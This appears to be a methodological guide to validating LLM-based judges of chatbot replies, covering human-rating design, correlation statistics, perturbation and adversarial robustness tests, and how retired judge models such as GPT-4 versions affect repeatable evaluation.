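All the judges on a panel can agree on a score that no user would give, so a team needs outside evidence to check whether the scores are right. Comparing a judge's scores with people's ratings shows how well it rates ordinary replies. Testing it on replies that the team has damaged on purpose shows whether it detects a particular mistake, even one that ordinary replies rarely contain.

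### Collecting the human ratings

The replies should come from the chatbots the team wants to compare, because results on older chatbots may not carry over. Ratings from Lin and Chen's LLM-Eval prompt correlated at 0.71 with people's overall ratings of the FED conversations. When Mendonça and colleagues used that prompt with GPT-4 on 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.38.

In a workable design, four chatbots answer the same 25 conversation histories, which gives 100 replies. At least three people rate each reply without seeing one another's ratings or the chatbot's name. They should get the same history and rubric as the judge. A short trial round should come first to find unclear instructions.

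The data for the 2025 competition on rating whole conversations (DSTC12) show what can go wrong with human ratings. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, reports that each conversation had only one rater, so nobody could measure agreement. Only 54 of the 185 development conversations had ratings for all ten qualities. The curiosity scale ran from 0 to 100 in the development data, but most ratings fell between 6 and 10. In the test data, the scale ran from 1 to 10, and some of the development raters had probably used a ten-point scale too.

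The team should measure how well the human raters agree with each other before it looks at the judge's scores. If they barely agree on a criterion, the description of that criterion needs revising, and a low correlation between their scores and the judge's is only weak evidence against the judge.

A team should set aside some of the rated replies until the prompt is finished. If it tries twenty prompts on the same replies and keeps the best one, it will overestimate how good that prompt is. Elizabeth and colleagues built one entry by choosing, for each quality, whichever of two methods had done better on their validation conversations. The combination did not do as well on the test conversations, although the change of scales may also have hurt it. To have 100 replies for the final test, a team needs perhaps 150 to 200 in total. All replies to the same conversation history should go in the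 same set, either the one used to develop the prompt or the one used for the final test.

### A worked example with 100 replies

Suppose three people have rated 100 replies from 1 to 5 for consistency with the conversation. The correlation between two people's ratings is 0.55 on average. The judge's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with the average of the three people's ratings.

A different sample of 100 replies would give a somewhat different figure. The usual way to calculate a 95% confidence interval converts the correlation r to a value z whose sampling error is nearly the same for every r:

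z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.693

standard error = 1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √97 = 0.102

z ± 1.96 × 0.102 = 0.494 to 0.892

Converting these limits back to correlations gives an interval of 0.46 to 0.71. The judge is clearly better than chance, but it could be mediocre or quite good. With 400 replies, the interval would be 0.53 to 0.66.

The formula assumes that the replies are independent, but four replies to one history share a topic and may be hard to judge for the same reason. To account for this, the script uses a bootstrap. It draws 25 histories at random from the 25 in the set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation from their replies. It does this 2,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

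Whether 0.60 is good depends on the people. If the three raters are equally reliable, the reliability of their average is

3 × 0.55 / (1 + 2 × 0.55) = 0.79

The square root of this, 0.89, is roughly the highest correlation even a perfect judge could reach. Treating the judge as a fourth rater is also useful. In this example, one person's ratings would correlate at about 0.62 with the average of the other two, and the judge's would correlate at about 0.57 with an average of two people. The judge is slightly less accurate than another person would be, though 100 replies are too few to be sure of such a small gap.

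A team that wants to block bad replies also needs to know what share of them the judge catches. If people consider 20 of the 100 replies bad and the judge catches 14, that share is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from 48% to 85% because it rests on only 20 replies. Adding more bad replies narrows the interval. The team should still calculate the correlation on the original sample, because the extra bad replies widen the range of quality and inflate any judge's correlation.

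After the test, the team should freeze everything that produced the scores, including the exact prompt, the dated version of the model, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the number of runs and the code that extracts the score. The dated version is needed because a provider can point a general name such as "gpt-4o" to a newer version.

### How well GPT-4 agreed with people

Zhang and colleagues compared judges on a much larger scale, with 30 models and twelve test sets, six of single replies and six of whole conversations. They also tested GPT-4, but only against human ratings, because GPT-4 had supplied the missing ratings. Their prompt asked for five ratings in one answer, and they averaged five runs.

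The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings of single replies. ChatGPT here is GPT-3.5.

| Criterion | Sets with human ratings | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4 | 0.704 | 0.576 | 0.616 |
| Specificity | 1 | 0.342 | 0.408 | 0.317 |
| Interestingness | 3 | 0.538 | 0.446 | 0.343 |
| Understandability | 3 | 0.558 | 0.424 | 0.384 |
| Overall quality | 6 | 0.677 | 0.542 | 0.601 |

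GPT-4 was the best judge on every criterion except specificity, where all three judges did poorly. The prompt named the criteria without defining them, so "specific" could mean either detailed or tailored to the conversation. The specificity result also comes from a single set of 375 replies. On whole conversations, GPT-4's correlations ranged from 0.534 for diversity to 0.760 for coherence, again on a single set, FED.

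These results also show why GPT-4's ratings are a poor substitute for people's. When Zhang and colleagues included the ratings GPT-4 had supplied, ChatGPT's correlation for specificity rose from 0.408 to 0.578, apparently because ChatGPT agreed with GPT-4 more than with people. On FED, they also ranked the judges once by agreement with people and once by agreement with GPT-4. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.95 for relevance but fell to its lowest, 0.55, for specificity, the criterion on which GPT-4 was weakest.

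Zhang and colleagues also tried averaging a judge's scores for the separate criteria instead of asking for an overall score. For six judges, not including GPT-4, the average agreed better with people's overall ratings in ten of twelve comparisons. Strong judges improved very little. On single replies, agreement rose from 0.542 to 0.564 for ChatGPT and from 0.601 to 0.602 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.404 to 0.476 for Chimera, an open model with 13 billion parameters. An average is therefore a reasonable summary for comparing chatbots, though it can still hide a serious inconsistency.

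### Damaging replies on purpose

A perturbation test takes a good reply, damages it in a known way and checks that its score falls. Zhang and colleagues started from conversations between people and calculated how often a judge noticed the damage:

R = (1/N) Σ yᵢ

where yᵢ = 1 if qᵢ − pᵢ > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here qᵢ is the score of the original reply, pᵢ is the score of the damaged version, and N is the number of pairs. The threshold θ, the smallest drop that counts, was 0.3 for random replies and 0.2 for the other kinds of damage to single replies. If an original scores 4.6 and its damaged version scores 4.5, the judge fails on that pair.

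GPT-4 wasn't in this test. The table shows R as a percentage for ChatGPT and PaLM 2.

| Damage | Score that should fall | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random reply from elsewhere | Relevance | 39.1% | 62.3% |
| A contradiction, such as a negated verb | Relevance | 10.2% | 52.9% |
| A wrong name | Relevance | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| A wrong pronoun | Relevance | 18.9% | 38.8% |
| Part of the reply repeated | Understandability | 13.9% | 12.7% |
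| Unnatural synonyms | Understandability | 45.1% | 30.7% |
| A dull reply | Interestingness | 10.7% | 43.3% |
| A dull reply | Specificity | 26.4% | 41.1% |

On average, ChatGPT detected 22.5% of the damage and PaLM 2 detected 40.1%, even though ChatGPT's average correlation with people's ratings was slightly higher (0.479 against 0.452). The correlations alone would have given no reason to expect such a difference in detection.

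Some of these failures are less serious than they look. The prompt was about relevance, and a reply that contradicts the conversation can still be relevant to it, as the steakhouse reply is. ChatGPT's 10.2% may partly reflect this choice of criterion. Automatic damage can also be harmless, because a reply that a script takes from another conversation, such as "Yes, I'd love to", may still fit the new one.

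ChatGPT lowered the relevance score by the required amount for fewer than four in ten random replies. This result is harder to excuse, because most random replies should make no sense.

### How a good correlation can hide a failure

A correlation is calculated over a whole sample of replies, so it can stay high even when the judge misses a fault that is rare in the sample. Suppose people and the judge agree perfectly on 95 replies, with 19 at each score from 1 to 5. Another five replies contradict the user, and people give each of them a 1 while the judge gives each a 5. The Pearson correlation over all 100 replies is still 0.82, although the judge missed every contradiction.

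A team can run a small perturbation test on its own replies. These changes to reply A would suit the restaurant chatbot:

| Change to reply A | Scores that should fall | Score that should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the steakhouse instead | Consistency | Naturalness |
| Change "Friday" to "Sunday" | Relevance, groundedness | Naturalness |
| Change "they take" to "they takes" | Naturalness | Consistency |
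| Repeat the user's question before the answer | Naturalness | Groundedness |
| Change "Try" to "You could try" | None | All |

The harmless edit in the last row matters because scores also vary by chance. With the spread of ratings in the earlier engagingness example, the difference between two averages of five ratings will exceed 0.2 about 31% of the time even when the replies are equally good. A detection rate of 35% at that threshold would be barely above the rate expected by chance. The rate for harmless edits shows how much of the apparent detection is noise, and the team can raise the threshold or the number of runs until that rate is low.

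Someone should also read about 20 of the damaged replies of each kind, to make sure that they are worse than the originals.

### Replies designed to fool the judge

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, built a tougher test. They used 100 everyday conversations from DailyDialog and 60 from Topical-Chat, and wrote up to 20 bad replies for each. The replies fall into four types:

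- Speaker tags: the real reply with "teacher:", "agent:" or "user:" in front of it.
- Fixed phrases: the same text for every conversation, such as "Hello" or "I don't know, what do you think?"
- Broken grammar: the real reply with its words reversed, shuffled, repeated or partly missing, or without punctuation.
- Repeated context: the previous message on its own or in front of the real reply. For Topical-Chat, there is also a version that only recites the given fact.

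They included speaker tags because an older trained measure, DialogRPT, had given higher scores to replies that began with "teacher:".

The GPT judges rated several criteria and overall quality from 1 to 5, while UniEval's score came from its answers to yes-or-no questions. The table shows the percentage of DailyDialog cases in which the real reply did not score higher than the bad one, so ties count as failures. "Direct" means the plain score, and "weighted" means the average score weighted by token probabilities.

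| Judge | Kendall correlation with people | Speaker tags | Fixed phrases | Broken grammar | Repeated context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.349 | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 0.508 | 11% | 4% | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.488 | 1% | 4% | 3% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.562 | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.526 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |

UniEval usually scored a reply that copied the conversation higher than the real one, probably because it had learned to treat similar wording as a sign of relevance. GPT-4o rarely made that mistake. When it scored replies directly, its main weakness was failing to mark down those with added speaker tags. Vasselli and colleagues attribute this to ties, since a reply with "user:" in front is nearly identical to the real one and both often got the same whole-number score.

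Weighted scores break most of these ties, which cut GPT-4o's failures on speaker tags from 27% to 3%. This is a better reason to use weighting than the correlations, which were slightly lower for weighted scores than for direct ones. On Topical-Chat, weighting lowered GPT-4o's correlation for groundedness from 0.533 to 0.132.

GPT-4o generally did better on Topical-Chat, with failure rates of at most 4% for every type of bad reply. Replies there average 23 tokens, compared with 8 in DailyDialog, and Vasselli and colleagues think longer replies make the damage easier to recognise. A team whose chatbot writes short messages should therefore not rely on results from Topical-Chat.

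A stray "agent:" is a formatting error that a script can remove before judging. Rewarding repetition is a more serious failure, because a team that picks replies by score could end up with a chatbot that repeats what users tell it.

### Finding faults as well as people do

People miss faults too, so a judge's errors are worth comparing with theirs. *Dialogue You Can Trust* (Ebubechukwu, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for GPT-4o, using 108 dialogues between people and older chatbots. Two people had marked each chatbot reply for seven faults, and GPT-4o marked the same replies.

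| Fault | Who was more accurate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | No significant difference | 0.70 |
| Contradicting itself | No significant difference | 0.52 |
| Contradicting the user | No significant difference | 0.23 |
| Ignoring the user | People | < 0.001 |
| Incorrect fact | People | < 0.001 |
| Irrelevance | GPT-4o | 0.004 |
| Lack of common sense | GPT-4o | < 0.001 |

In Ebubechukwu and colleagues' results, GPT-4o did about as well as people on redundancy and self-contradiction. This doesn't support the claim in their abstract that GPT-4o struggles with both.

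However, their scoring method inflates GPT-4o's accuracy by counting any answer it gave as correct when the two people disagreed about a reply. Suppose two people agree on 80% of replies, and a judge is right on only three quarters of those. The judge gets 60% from those replies and another 20% from the disputed ones. Its accuracy is then 80%, the same as the agreement between the people.

When faults are rare, accuracy is also a weak measure, and the number of faults the judge catches is much more informative. Mendonça and colleagues had three experts mark the 100 dialogues by GPT-3.5, and a majority found 12 of them incoherent. GPT-4 called six dialogues incoherent and was right about two, so it missed ten and raised four false alarms. Its accuracy was 86%, while a judge that called every dialogue coherent would have scored 88%.

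In SODA-EVAL, by contrast, GPT-4 reported many coherence faults, and people accepted most of them. There GPT-4 had to list the faults in one reply instead of giving a whole dialogue a yes-or-no mark. The two studies sampled dialogues differently, but the question format may explain part of the gap in results.

### Newer judges

In the 2025 DSTC12 competition, which allowed only small open models, the best entry was a baseline with an average correlation of just 0.17. Even this slightly overstates its performance, because the organisers, Mendonça and colleagues, averaged the absolute values of the correlations in case some teams had reversed a scale. A judge therefore earned credit even for ranking conversations in reverse. The baseline had negative correlations for trust, skill and proactivity, and its average falls to 0.12 when the signs are kept.

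Every automatic measure also rated the chatbot Mistral higher, relative to the other chatbots, than people did. Students had talked to six chatbots for about 15 turns each and then rated their own conversations. They may have noticed something about Mistral that isn't visible in the text, or the judges may have shared a bias towards its style. Either way, comparing the judges with each other would not have revealed the discrepancy.

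*SIT-Eval* (2026) tested a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on planted faults in maths-tutoring conversations, and 84.4% of its decisions were correct. To check the labels, Mussabayev and colleagues had 100 of the conversations reviewed by three experts, who considered only 0.85% of the items faulty.

Accuracy varied widely between rules. Claude was right 100% of the time on one rule about emotional intelligence and 99% of the time on handling distractions, but 77% on the rule against giving away information and 72% on adapting explanations to the student. The same model wrote the conversations, which may have made them easier for it to judge.

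Claude's strictness matters more with real chatbots than in the test, where about half of the replies broke a rule. The published ratio of errors implies that Claude wrongly flagged roughly 22% of the good replies and missed 9% of the bad ones. At those rates, if a real chatbot tutor broke a rule in 5% of its replies, Claude would flag about 25% of all the replies, and fewer than one in five of those flags would be correct.

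If the error rates are the same on real replies, a team can correct the total:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The corrected value is (0.253 − 0.219) / (0.907 − 0.219), or about 0.05. The correction works for a chatbot's average but doesn't show which flags are wrong.

Mussabayev and colleagues also checked whether Claude favoured its own tutoring by having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the two best tutors again. Claude still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 84.3% to 79.0%. They describe the gap as unchanged, but it shrank from nine points in their main results (82% to 73%) to about five with the new judge.

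Two other studies from 2026 suggest that newer judges agree well with people on criteria that have a clear answer, as in Frohn's study of maths explanations, but less well on general qualities, such as coherence in *Dialogue SWE-Bench*.

### When the judge model changes

A team that uses a provider's model as its judge can keep the prompt fixed but can't control how long the model stays available. OpenAI classifies its models as active, deprecated or shut down. Active models have no retirement date, deprecated ones work until a set date, and shut-down ones no longer accept requests through the standard interface.

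Most of the GPT-4 versions used in published studies have been shut down or soon will be. OpenAI switched off old versions of GPT-4 on October 23, 2026 (Batista, 2026, *Fim de uma era*). The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Models | Shutdown |
|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo, gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-5, o3 | Between November 30 and December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | January 14, 2027 |

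Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the October models. The January date comes from Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum gives the same date. Vasselli and colleagues used gpt-4o-2024-05-13 as the main judge in their test, so nobody can now repeat that test through OpenAI with the same judge.

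Replacement models are eventually retired too. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) covers the retirement of GPT-5 and o3, as well as a deadline for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge in *SIT-Eval*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists recommended replacements for many retiring models. These are sensible first candidates, but they may score replies differently from the models they replace.

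Vasselli and colleagues show how much can change between versions. They ran the same prompt on three versions of GPT-4 with DailyDialog:

| Version | Kendall correlation with people | Failed on "agent:" | Failed on "user:" | Failed on repeated message plus reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 0.548 | 67% | 67% | 8% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 0.560 | 79% | 86% | 17% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 0.562 | 42% | 39% | 11% |

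The last two versions agreed with people equally well, but one failed on "user:" more than twice as often as the other. The January version had a slightly higher correlation than its predecessor but did worse on all three kinds of bad reply.

The best time to test a new judge is while the old one still works, so the team can run both on the same human-rated replies, starting with the unchanged prompt. Suppose that on 100 replies the old judge correlates with people at 0.60, the new one correlates with people at 0.66, and the two judges correlate with each other at 0.80. A standard test for correlations that share the same human ratings gives a p-value of about 0.21, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

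The team should also test the new judge on the damaged replies and run the four-way test with clean and clumsy earlier messages. If the new judge is stricter or more lenient than the old one, the team has to set a new pass mark. It may also have to change how it calculates the score, for example if the new model doesn't return token probabilities.

Scores from the old and new judges don't belong on the same graph. If a chatbot's average rises from 3.8 to 4.1 in the month the judge changed, the cause could be the new judge or a change in the chatbot. To separate the two effects, the team can have the new judge rescore stored replies from the previous chatbot, which requires keeping the conversation histories and replies as well as the scores.

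A team that stores its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it, without forced changes, for as long as its hardware and software can run it. The model may be a weaker judge, but the team can run it alongside a stronger hosted one. If the hosted judge's scores jump after an update while the stored judge's scores for the same replies stay level, the update is the likely cause.
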